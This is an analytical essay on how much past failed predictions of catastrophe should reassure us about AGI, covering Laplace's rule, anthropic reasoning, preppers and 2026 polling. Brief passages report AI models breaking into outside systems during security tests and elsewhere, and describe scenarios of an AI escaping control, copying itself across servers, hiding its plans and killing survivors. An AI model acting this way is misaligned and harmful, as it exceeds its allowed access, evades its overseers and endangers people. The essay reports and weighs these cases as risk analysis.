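Ben Landau-Taylor makes a careful version of this argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026). He dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attack. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, then a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun. Others expected overpopulation,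 exhausted resources, pollution or global warming to destroy civilization.

According to Landau-Taylor, these fears spread in much the same way. Thinkers describe something that would end civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then give a vivid account of it happening within a decade or two, which rests on much shakier assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the account without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

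Intelligent people found the arguments for earlier, failed predictions of doom convincing, so the fact that intelligent people now find the argument about AI convincing is weak evidence that it is right. This reasoning is stronger than a list of people who were wrong. Landau-Taylor still thinks each prediction has to be judged on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time.

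### Famines and computer dates

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known failed forecast. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. A later wording, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), extended the period for the famines to the end of the 1980s.

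The death rate fell instead, from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). Famines often killed more than 10 million people per decade up to the 1960s and now kill one to two million, according to Our World in Data figures reported in Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*.

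Ehrlich later claimed that at least 200 million people had starved since 1968. Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism* accepts that hunger has killed on this scale, but replies that his book predicted something far worse. The reply is fair, because chronic hunger was already killing millions of people a year when Ehrlich wrote, and he forecast a sharp rise.

Ehrlich had extended an exponential curve of population growth. Cambridge University Press attributes his failure largely to the "green revolution" in farming, which greatly increased harvests. The population grew from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion today, but the food supply per person also grew by more than a third. Ehrlich was therefore roughly right that growth would continue but badly wrong about its effects. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by correctly forecasting its abilities but misjudging their effects.

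The year-2000 computer problem is harder to score. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, and some people expected power grids, banks and air traffic control to fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When the date came, the failures were minor. In one of the more serious ones, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

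Skeptics of the Y2K repairs point out that countries such as Italy and Russia started late, spent far less and also had little trouble. Defenders answer that these countries depended less on computers and used software that others had already fixed. Both points are reasonable, and nobody can test what would have happened without the repairs. Programmers did find and correct errors, so the danger was real, but its size remains in dispute.

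### What fifty failures would show

Suppose someone collects 50 predictions of a civilization-ending disaster, all of which failed. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into a probability. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next prediction comes true is

1 / (N + 2)

With N at 50, this is 1 in 52, or about 2%. A town has about the same chance of being hit by a 100-year flood in the next two years, and people buy insurance against such floods. The rule gives an even chance that at least one of the next 51 predictions will come true.

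The rule assumes that every prediction has the same unknown chance p of coming true, that the predictions are independent, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any results came in. For a given p, the probability of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Averaging the values of p, weighted by that probability, gives 1 / (N + 2).

The assumption about the starting point is the easiest to attack, because with no record the rule gives the first prediction a 50% chance, which is absurd for the end of civilization. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* therefore argues that the rule's estimates are too high for most unprecedented events, and replaces the rule with 1 / (N + M + 2), where the forecaster chooses M to make the starting probability reasonable. An M of 98 makes it 1 in 100. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, also starts at 50% but gives more weight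 to very low and very high values of p.

| Failed predictions | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 8% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Five failures, or even 50, change little for someone whose starting estimate is 1 in 100. The number of predictions on the list matters for someone who starts from Laplace's assumption, because the failures then change the estimate a great deal.

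The predictions on any real list are also not independent. Ehrlich, for example, later helped organize the campaign that spread the theory of nuclear winter. If the 50 predictions came from only ten groups, each with one basic argument, setting N at 10 would be more accurate, and Laplace's rule would give 8%.

The assumption of a constant chance is probably wrong too, because a nuclear arsenal can do more damage than gunpowder. *Memetic Judo #1* argues that the damage a technology can do, which the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy calls its "blast radius", will eventually cover the whole Earth. Suppose the first ten predictions each had a 0.1% chance of coming true, and the chance doubled with every further ten. There would still be a 73% chance that all 50 failed, but the next one would have a 3.2% chance of coming true. A skeptic who relies on the record of failed predictions is assuming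 that the chance stays flat, and forecasts that assumed a flat trend have failed before, as they did for solar power.

Fifty failed predictions are strong evidence against the view that such predictions should usually be believed. If each had had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance of all 50 failing would have been about 0.5%.

### Which predictions to count

A skeptic who cites only one failed prediction has a much weaker argument. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mocked the argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument. Everyone already knew that at least one past fear had been groundless, so one more example should change nobody's mind. An example picked at random from all past fears would be slight evidence, but people who argue this way look for fears that came to nothing.

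Alexander adds that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded gasoline and al-Qaeda. Anyone who cites false alarms as a reason to relax would have to show that they are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anybody has. He admits that his own side argues the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen, but this story proves as little about AI as the one about coffee.

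These objections are weaker against Landau-Taylor, who describes a pattern across a century. The ignored dangers Alexander cites also did not threaten civilization, so they belong on a different list from Landau-Taylor's. But several of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list have never been tested. The theory of nuclear winter describes what would follow a large nuclear war, which has never happened. Landau-Taylor argues that smoke from oil fires and wildfires has behaved differently from what the models implied. This is evidence against the theory, but it is not the same as a forecast's date passing without the predicted catastrophe.

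Scoring each prediction as right or wrong also discards information. The war Baldwin feared did come, and it killed about 7% of Europe's population. He was wrong that civilization would end, but his warning would have helped a listener who prepared for the bombing of cities.

Will Petillo, in a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, would count only predictions that many relevant scientists supported. Of the four he lists, mass starvation was a false alarm, and he considers ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear war real dangers that people have so far averted or reduced. He wrote the list from memory, and four cases are too few to show how often such predictions fail. Ozone depletion is a strong example of prevention because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible and the damage stopped growing. It is much harder to tell how much of the avoidance of nuclear war was due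 to prevention and how much to luck.

If just one of the 50 failed predictions was of a real danger that people averted, the general form of Laplace's rule, (successes + 1) / (N + 2), gives a 2 in 52 chance, or nearly 4%, that the next predicted danger is real. Anyone deciding whether to act needs this figure, because it is the chance of disaster if nobody does.

AGI belongs to other reference classes besides failed predictions. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected several and calculated what each would imply about superhuman AGI over fifty years. The table shows some of the results.

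| Reference class | What it measures | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0–59% |
| Asteroids, engineered diseases and similar threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

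The first row includes the large animals that went extinct soon after humans reached new continents. The second resembles the calculation from failed predictions. Its figures depend heavily on the starting assumption because no invention has caused human extinction. The averaging method also matters, since a geometric mean gives 0.5% instead of 6.7% for the first row.

Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The estimates of how much of humanity's resources AGI would come to control are much higher, from 5% to 60%. Someone who sees AGI as another invention will therefore worry less than someone who sees it as a new species.

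Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that it is useful to know which one a person needs to reach a very high or very low estimate of extinction risk. Most of these reference classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%.

### Nobody records an extinction

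*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* answers the skeptics by pointing to observation selection bias. Anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the past was, so our survival so far should not reassure us.

The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). In their example, a giant volcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. That gives a 50% chance that the volcano doesn't erupt and humanity survives, and a 5% chance that it erupts and humanity survives. Only 5 in 55 surviving histories, or 9%, include an eruption, so the true risk of an eruption is 5.5 times what survivors would tend to see in their records. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues would place no confidence in probability estimates based on history.

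Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out a second effect, which cancels the first: survival is itself evidence that the risk was low. To see how much this matters, suppose that 50 predictions of extinction have failed. Suppose also that either each prediction had a 10% chance of coming true or each had a 0.1% chance, and that both possibilities seemed equally likely at first.

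| | 10% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at first | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that humanity survives all 50 | 0.5% | 95% |
| Probability if survival is evidence | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Probability if survival is not evidence | 50% | 50% |

The third row comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the chance of survival and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With these updated probabilities, the next prediction has about a 0.15% chance of coming true. Someone who treats survival as guaranteed keeps each possibility at 50% and gives the next prediction about a 5% chance.

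An example in *Against Anthropic Shadow* supports Thomas's position. A player picks one of two guns at random for Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player survives the first round and must choose a gun for a second. If survival were no evidence, there would be no reason to keep the same gun. But a player who plans to keep it has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about 1 chance in 1,000, because surviving both would mean surviving the dangerous gun. Jonas Moss, a commenter, objected that survivors see only the histories in which they survive. That is true, but a survivor who switched guns for that reason would probably die.

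Observation selection cannot explain why predictions of smaller disasters failed. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive to record them. In the formula that Ćirković and colleagues use, the true risk exceeds the recorded one by a factor of (1 − P + PQ) / Q, where P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. When Q is 1, as with these famines, the factor is 1 and the record needs no correction. It also needs none for the year-2000 problem or for most of the disasters on Landau-Taylor's list.

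Survival is strong evidence only about dangers that people faced. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of surviving the 200,000 years it has existed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses this reasoning to estimate an upper limit on the risk from natural causes, and excludes risks that people create. Almost all of those 200,000 years passed without computers, so surviving them doesn't show that AGI is safe.

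### Base rates as a check on vivid stories

Despite the objections to base rates, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, gives reasons not to drop them and judge the case for AI catastrophe purely by its arguments. A small group of able people has spent years developing arguments that AGI will be catastrophic. No comparable group has developed the opposing arguments, because people who find the idea silly work on something else. A fair-minded newcomer will therefore meet better arguments for catastrophe than against it, whether or not catastrophe is likely.

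Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning. People tend to overestimate the overall probability of such chains, as they did in Bar-Hillel's experiment with marbles. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a 33% chance of being true. Sempere thinks AI risk is more like such a chain than a set of separate routes to disaster, but he still puts the chance of doom at around 10%. He thinks estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes are probably wrong.

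A forecaster who accepts no reference class has no way to notice an estimate that is far too high or far too low. Some people still reject every comparison because AGI would be unlike anything before it. People who predicted disaster from the bomber in 1932 or from a population of 3.5 billion in 1968 could have rejected past cases for the same reason, since both were new, and they would still have been wrong.

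*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* opens by quoting the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted higher standards of evidence for apocalyptic predictions than for other claims. This rule is sensible for deciding what to believe but less suitable for deciding what to prepare for, because a 2% chance of everyone dying is serious even if the evidence never improves.

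### Combining a base rate with specific evidence

Freitas-Groff recommends starting from a base rate and then adjusting it for the particular arguments. The adjustment is easiest with odds. The forecaster estimates how many times more likely a piece of evidence would be if AGI were going to cause a catastrophe than if it were not, and multiplies the odds by that ratio. For example, a probability of 1 in 52 equals odds of 1 to 51. Multiplying by a ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 51, or a probability of 5.6%.

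Evidence that would probably have turned up even if AI were harmless has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change the estimate of risk. Vivid scenarios and alarming charts are examples, since they also accompanied failed predictions of catastrophe. A worrying result from a test of AI systems has a higher ratio if harmless systems would rarely produce it.

Several people's views count as separate evidence only if they reached them independently. *Memetic Judo #1* cites the concern of three leading researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. With a likelihood ratio of 3 for each researcher's concern, the combined ratio would be 27 if their views were independent, but closer to 3 if all three relied on the same argument.

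The table shows where different starting points lead.

| Starting probability | After a combined ratio of 3 | After a combined ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 52 | 5.6% | 37% |
| 1 in 6 | 38% | 86% |

Anyone who starts from 1 in 52 and ends at 80% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 204, and should be able to name that evidence or defend a higher starting point. Someone who starts from 1 in 52 and ends below 0.1% needs evidence that is about 20 times more likely if AGI is harmless than if it is catastrophic. Two people can also agree about all the evidence on AI and still reach estimates more than a thousandfold apart, if one started from the rate of asteroid catastrophes and the other from the rate at which animals died out when humans arrived. They would learn more by arguing about which of those cases AGI resembles than by exchanging more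 news about AI.

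## What preppers prepare for, and where AI comes in

Many preppers get ready for disasters they don't expect to see. For *Preparing for the Unknown… Unknowns*, Mills (2018) interviewed 39 preppers in 18 American states between March and November 2014. He found them through prepping websites and typically stayed with a family for three or four days, looking over its supplies and helping with work such as butchering livestock. Earlier writers, some of whom had only studied television shows about prepping, had portrayed preppers as certain that civilization was about to collapse for good.

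The preppers Mills met had no such certainty. Ten of them called their supplies an insurance policy, and another compared prepping to wearing a seat belt. They thought even a severe disaster would be temporary. Most had stored no more than a few months' supplies, and only one couple had a bunker.

The preppers usually gave several dangers as their reasons for preparing: terrorist attacks, foreign wars, infectious disease, damage to the power grid, natural disasters and economic collapse. They thought none was particularly likely on its own, but that the combined risk was too large to ignore. They were right that small risks can add up. If six independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is 5.9% in a year and 84% over 30 years. People in Bar-Hillel's experiment with marbles underestimated this kind of combined probability, so preppers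 may reason better than most people on this point.

Preppers did not usually list AI among the dangers. Adding it would change little for a household that prepares in this way. A seventh disaster with a 1% yearly chance would raise the risk of at least one disaster in a year from 5.9% to 6.8%, and the household would still store food, water and medicine.

### Where the fears come from

All of Mills's preppers said news coverage of past disasters had influenced their decision to start prepping. They most often mentioned Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. A woman in New Mexico, more than a thousand kilometers away, said "a light came on" as she watched the coverage.

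Current news kept them worried after that. Unprompted, 32 of the 39 brought up Ebola and the terrorist group ISIS, the two biggest disaster stories during Mills's fieldwork. Ebola went on to infect four people in the United States. Official advice also encouraged prepping. One man became more interested after learning that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) recommended storing two weeks of water, and another started prepping because official warnings described his part of northern California as unusually prone to floods.

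These preppers judged the future by past disasters, mostly ones that had happened to other people. The communities that bought flood insurance after seeing a nearby flood on television did the same. The preppers may also have given some rare events too much weight, as the students in the gambling experiment did when they read the odds instead of sampling.

News coverage can't be the whole explanation, because most Americans see the same news and don't become preppers. Mills leaves open why some people do, and he calls any generalization from his sample tentative. His respondents were volunteers recalling how they started prepping, sometimes years later.

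Some of the disasters that worry preppers most have never happened. The Washington Examiner's *Preppers list grid security, EMP attack, and civil war as top threats* reports a 2023 survey of about 200 preppers. A majority said their biggest worry was the destruction of the electric grid, for example by a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that an enemy could use to disable electronics. The next biggest worries were an economic collapse leading to violence and another pandemic. Preppers also worried about political divisions, and 41% listed civil war as a grave risk.

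Fortitude Ranch, which ran the survey, sells places in rural retreats, so it benefits when people share these fears. Its respondents may also be more worried than other preppers. AI isn't among the top threats in the newspaper's account, but that doesn't show that respondents dismissed it if they had to choose from a list that left it out.

No enemy has ever shut down the American grid with an electromagnetic pulse. People learned about this danger from forecasts, including a congressional panel's warning that a major grid failure could kill 90% of those who depend on it. Preppers who rank it first count against the usual explanation for why preppers leave out AGI, which is that they prepare only for what they have lived through. However, a pulse or a solar flare is sudden, and taking it seriously requires no judgment about growth, so these preppers could still be bad at projecting trends.

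### A prepper site that warns about AI

SurvivalBlog, a well-known source of prepping advice, says it has warned about AI since 2014, the year Mills did his interviews. In a recent article, the site's founder calls AI's advance an "exponential progression" and uses "geometric growth" rather than linear growth as the basis for a list of predictions with dates.

The table shows five of the eight predictions.

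| Date | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 2026 | AI becomes the main driver of economic growth in Western countries |
| 2029 | AI's demand for power strains the grid |
| 2030 | Rival AIs compete through cyberattacks between multinational companies |
| 2032 | An AI becomes self-aware and openly acts in its own interest |
| 2033 | Humanity divides into camps for and against AI |

Only the first date has arrived, and the growth figures for 2026 are not yet complete. The prediction for 2029 will be hard to score because the article doesn't define "strain". The failures that alarmed Americans in November 2026 were in computer systems, not the power supply.

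Some events already partly resemble the last two predictions. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, which is alarming but different from acting in their own interest. The division into camps may come earlier than 2033. *AI #195*, Zvi's newsletter from November 2026, mentions a protest at Anthropic and an attempt to stop AI companies by suing them.

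SurvivalBlog's article names no growing quantity and gives no doubling time, so its dates don't follow from the exponential growth it describes. In *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI*, SurvivalBlog's founder fears that an AI could escape human control much sooner and copy itself across the world's servers "perhaps within months". The founder is not stuck on a first guess, since one post names 2032 and the other the coming months, but the gap between those dates also suggests that neither rests on a calculation.

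According to the founder, if an AI got out of control, people would have to shut down the power grid and the internet, which might cause a depression lasting fifty or sixty years. Preppers already know this kind of disaster, so the advice to readers is much the same as it would be for a solar flare. They should live off the grid, plant a large vegetable garden, learn to barter, arm themselves and build a network of trusted friends.

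Preppers have had access to the argument about AI for years, from a source that many of them would trust more than a technology company. However, one site's warnings don't show what its readers believe.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several computer failures disrupted daily life in the United States. Microsoft's email service went down on November 12, and the next day a fault in the aviation system halted flights nationwide. Banks, government systems and Apple's payment service also had trouble within about a week. Diaz (2026) reports in *Preppers aren't afraid of an outage* that many people turned to preppers for tips.

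The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. Zvi is sarcastic about the many assurances that week, but he repeats mundane explanations, that AI use had overloaded a system or that a hurried security repair had crashed it. AI contributed indirectly to some of this, since organizations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. Such an outage is weak evidence about AGI, because computer systems also crashed regularly before anyone used AI to look for flaws.

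Interest in prepping still jumped. KJZZ's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026) quotes Krystal Christensen, who makes preparedness videos and estimated that ten times as many people were asking questions. Derrick James, a prepper in rural Maine, said that an emergency radio he mentioned in a video sold out on Amazon in two days and that the price of military ready-to-eat meals had doubled. Both could gain viewers from public anxiety, but they are also well placed to notice it.

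James told Diaz that such interest comes in cycles and also rose after Katrina and during the COVID-19 pandemic. If it fades the way demand for flood insurance fades after a flood, many people who bought supplies in November 2026 will let them run out.

Some of the buying had begun several days before the first outage. KJZZ's November 20 report describes a video, posted by Christensen 13 days earlier, that shows a Costco in Utah with only a few boxes left of generators and other usually plentiful goods. By then the Pentagon had announced that it was preparing major bases to operate without outside support in case of a war or cyberattack, and European governments had told their citizens to gather essential supplies.

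Britain had a similar rush. In late October the government began a three-year campaign called "Be Ready", advising people to store tinned food, bottled water, a torch and a wind-up radio. In *From power generators to CB radios*, Coffey quotes the co-owner of one prepping shop as saying that more than eight in ten orders over the following week included a radio.

A half-empty store and a single shop are weak evidence, but they suggest that a warning alone can make people prepare. These warnings came from governments, concerned power cuts and shortages that everyone can picture, and included advice on what to buy. Predictions about AGI usually lack these advantages.

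### AI among the reasons to prepare

Even before the outages, some newer preppers were preparing partly because of AI. Teri Brown, who lives in the Denver suburbs, told NPR that worries about the power grid, AI and political unrest had been pushing her to prepare. She and her husband had started a couple of months earlier and now have extra food and two 55-gallon water tanks. When full, the tanks would last two people about eight weeks at a gallon per person per day. Brown's account doesn't separate her three reasons, so we can't tell whether AI alone would have been enough to make her prepare.

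Others prepare mainly for the internet to fail. Antena 3, retelling a *New York Times* article, describes these "digital preppers" and their most prominent teachers. One is Liz Howard, a cybersecurity expert in California with hundreds of thousands of followers, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10%. Howard and others recommend pouches that block electromagnetic signals, and they show people how to improvise a battery. Some explain how to use a radio when phone towers fail, or how to download maps, first aid guides and the whole of Wikipedia.

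None of these measures would protect anyone from extinction. Howard takes that danger seriously but still teaches people to cope with a much smaller one, presumably because preparation can help with it. Preparations are therefore a poor guide to what a person fears most. Someone who saw only the radios and the downloaded encyclopedia might conclude that their owner had never thought about AGI.

Preparing can also be a way of coping with fear. Deana Burke, a technology journalist in the same circle, says that people can either watch what is happening or try to have a little control. A British prepper whom Coffey interviewed began taking the hobby more seriously in 2016 because he expected disruptions from climate change and political instability, and he found it "quite psychologically soothing". Preparing would calm him just as much if his forecast were wrong.

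Alarm rose among people who study AI risk in the same month, but for a different reason. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) names METR's study of AI research at Anthropic as the most influential new evidence. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The article treats such an early date as an outlier, since most people even in this small community expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

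These researchers responded to a measured trend without waiting for a disaster, so they are an example of people who do extend a curve, though not necessarily correctly. Many of them also believed in the danger before they saw the new data, so they needed less persuading than a skeptical prepper would have.

Nikola Jurkovic, an AI safety researcher, wrote an article for the wider public in late November titled "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), the article describes threats to human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods. The outages about two weeks earlier can't have caused the belief behind it, because Jurkovic had already written in *Mourning a life without AI* that the world as we know it probably wouldn't last more than a decade.

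That earlier essay opens with Jurkovic looking at a pair of winter boots and thinking that there would probably never be a need to buy another pair. Expecting AGI soon can thus lead someone to buy less for the future. A prepper who stores ten years of goods is betting that the world will stay recognizable enough for the goods to be useful.

### Whether supplies would help

A prepper who judges growth correctly may still leave AGI off the list, because stored food helps in an outage but does nothing against extinction. A reader of the self-published AGI guide described at the start raised this objection with its author. The reader agreed that AGI was a large risk, and supported prepping enough to want the United States to spend a thousand times more on preparing for nuclear war.

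The reader reasoned that a superhuman AGI would be very good at making plans and keeping them secret, so by the time it disrupted anyone's food or electricity, it would already have an overwhelming advantage. It would also have a motive to kill the survivors, since they might build a competing AGI. The reader could imagine an AGI that seized the power stations and then left people alone, but thought this so unlikely that the effort of preparing for it would be better spent on preventing AGI.

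The guide's author answered that extinction is only one possible outcome. Markets might collapse while people still controlled the AI, or several AIs might fight each other and damage the systems people depend on. The author thought that humanity would probably survive and that most of the risk lay in the stages before full AGI. Another reader partly agreed, expecting one to three years between the first AGI and the point when machines could remake the world. During that time, human institutions might behave erratically and stores might not stay stocked.

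The author weakened this case by adding that even one scenario with a slim chance of survival would justify spending all one's time and money on it. Nothing in the guide is so extreme, and the author mentions a budget of around €2,000. The rule would also justify preparing without limit for every other conceivable disaster.

The two sides disagree about how likely a severe but survivable breakdown is, and this affects the value of supplies much more than their disagreement about extinction does. Suppose, as an invented example, that supplies cut a person's chance of dying in a breakdown from 5% to 3% and make no difference otherwise.

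| Chance of extinction | Chance of a survivable breakdown | Risk of death without supplies | Risk of death with supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 50.05% | 50.03% |

In the first three rows, supplies save the person's life in 1 case out of 500, whatever the chance of extinction. In the last row, the figure is 1 in 5,000. Someone who becomes much more afraid of extinction therefore has no more reason to store food, unless they also come to expect more survivable breakdowns.

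The example also shows how both sides can be right. Supplies barely change the total risk in the second and third rows, as the critic says. But at €2,000 per person, a 1-in-500 chance of saving a life costs €1 million per life saved, and US safety agencies commonly accept costs several times as high. In the last row the cost is €10 million, which is much poorer value. Cheap, general-purpose supplies are easier to justify than a bunker because they also help in storms, ordinary blackouts, and pandemics or cyberattacks created with AI.

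People who already have such supplies need to buy little more to prepare for AGI. One reader of the guide complained that it contained hardly any advice specific to AGI. So many preppers may leave AGI out of their plans because it doesn't call for a separate one.

People sometimes prepare even when they doubt it will help, though. The News International's *What happens if the internet goes down for good?* (2026) cites a 2024 FEMA survey in which 83% of respondents had taken at least three steps to prepare for disasters. Only 32% were confident that the steps would help them survive. If both figures refer to the same group, at least 51% had taken precautions without being confident that they would help. Most such steps are cheap and familiar, so the finding may not extend to preparations for AGI.

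### Waiting, and what preparation tells others

The post *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* gives another reason to prepare. Its author warns people that AGI could cause a catastrophe within about 20 years, but finds that they often don't believe the warning because the author doesn't act like someone who expects a catastrophe. Learning to live without electricity or supply chains would be an honest signal of that belief, since few people would go to so much trouble if they didn't hold it.

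The signal could also backfire. The author worries that, because preppers have a reputation as conspiracy theorists, AGI risk would seem like one more odd belief. Brown rarely mentions even her ordinary prepping because she thinks it makes her look like "a tinfoil hat person". And even a convincing signal shows only that the person is sincere, as were the families who stocked up for a year-2000 collapse that never came.

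In reply to the post, one reader argues that preparing now would hardly help. Either AGI will turn out not to be very dangerous, or it will kill people no matter what they have stored, or it will bring civilization down slowly enough to leave plenty of time to prepare. Supplies bought today would matter only if AGI caused a sudden collapse that people could still survive, and the reader gives that almost no probability.

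The reply's weak point is its assumption that people could prepare later. Even with years of warning, they might all start shopping in the same week, as buyers of radios and generators did in November 2026. Two weeks of food costs little, but it can be impossible to buy for those who wait. The reply is more convincing about expensive measures such as moving to a remote farm, since someone could give up a career to prepare for a disaster that never comes.

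Researchers could find out why preppers leave out AGI by asking them separately how likely they think an AGI disaster is, when they expect one, and how much their supplies would help. Preppers who underestimate growth should give later dates than the growth rate they accept implies, and should do badly on a standard compound-interest test. Those who think stored food wouldn't help against AGI might give an early date and a high risk but have bought no supplies because of it.

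## What the general public believes about AI risk, and why

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI, and many worry that it could end humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only a quarter were unconcerned, although few people treat the danger as urgent.

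General unease about AI has also grown. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. In October, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and the research center NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

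### Worry, probability and priority

People can worry about a disaster they think unlikely, or expect one and still care more about other problems. The table shows how much the answers depend on whether a poll asks about worry, likelihood or priority. YouGov's *AI* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) each polled about 1,100 people. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

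| Answer | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | March–April 2026 | YouGov |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant risk of doing so | 37% | September 2026 | The Blaze |
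| There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | October 2026 | The Pulse of NH |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | May–June 2026 | Jain |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% | August 2025 | YouGov |
| AI is one of the voter's two most important issues | 6% | May–June 2026 | Jain |

The first two questions measure worry. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction can reasonably be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, so Quinnipiac's 73% is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. YouGov's question is ambiguous too, because a person might be unconcerned about an outcome that they think is unlikely or that they think nobody can prevent. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose. That option, the different wording and the six months between the polls could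 all have contributed to the gap between 45% and 73%.

The next three rows come closer to measuring probability, but none gives a number. A person might call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk and a 5% chance of losing a job a low one.

Some answers also conflict. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) describes a poll in which 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. But 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, so at least 24% called both likely. Many people have probably not thought much about the question before a pollster asks it, and agree with whatever sounds plausible.

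Far fewer people treat AI risk as a priority than worry about it or think it likely. In Jain's survey, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as a top-two issue, and they made up more than 90% of those who thought extinction likely. When YouGov asked in 2025 about the most likely causes of extinction, AI came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI might rank higher now.

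### Why extinction ranks below jobs and hacking

Even among the dangers of AI, extinction ranks low. In the October poll described by The Pulse of NH, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, 54% that it would increase inequality, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. In YouGov's spring poll, 81% were concerned about deepfakes (fake video and audio) and 76% about jobs.

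Part of this order is sensible. People don't need a theory about future AI to believe in the dangers of AI hacking and deepfakes, because AI models had already broken into real companies' systems by October, and deepfakes are common.

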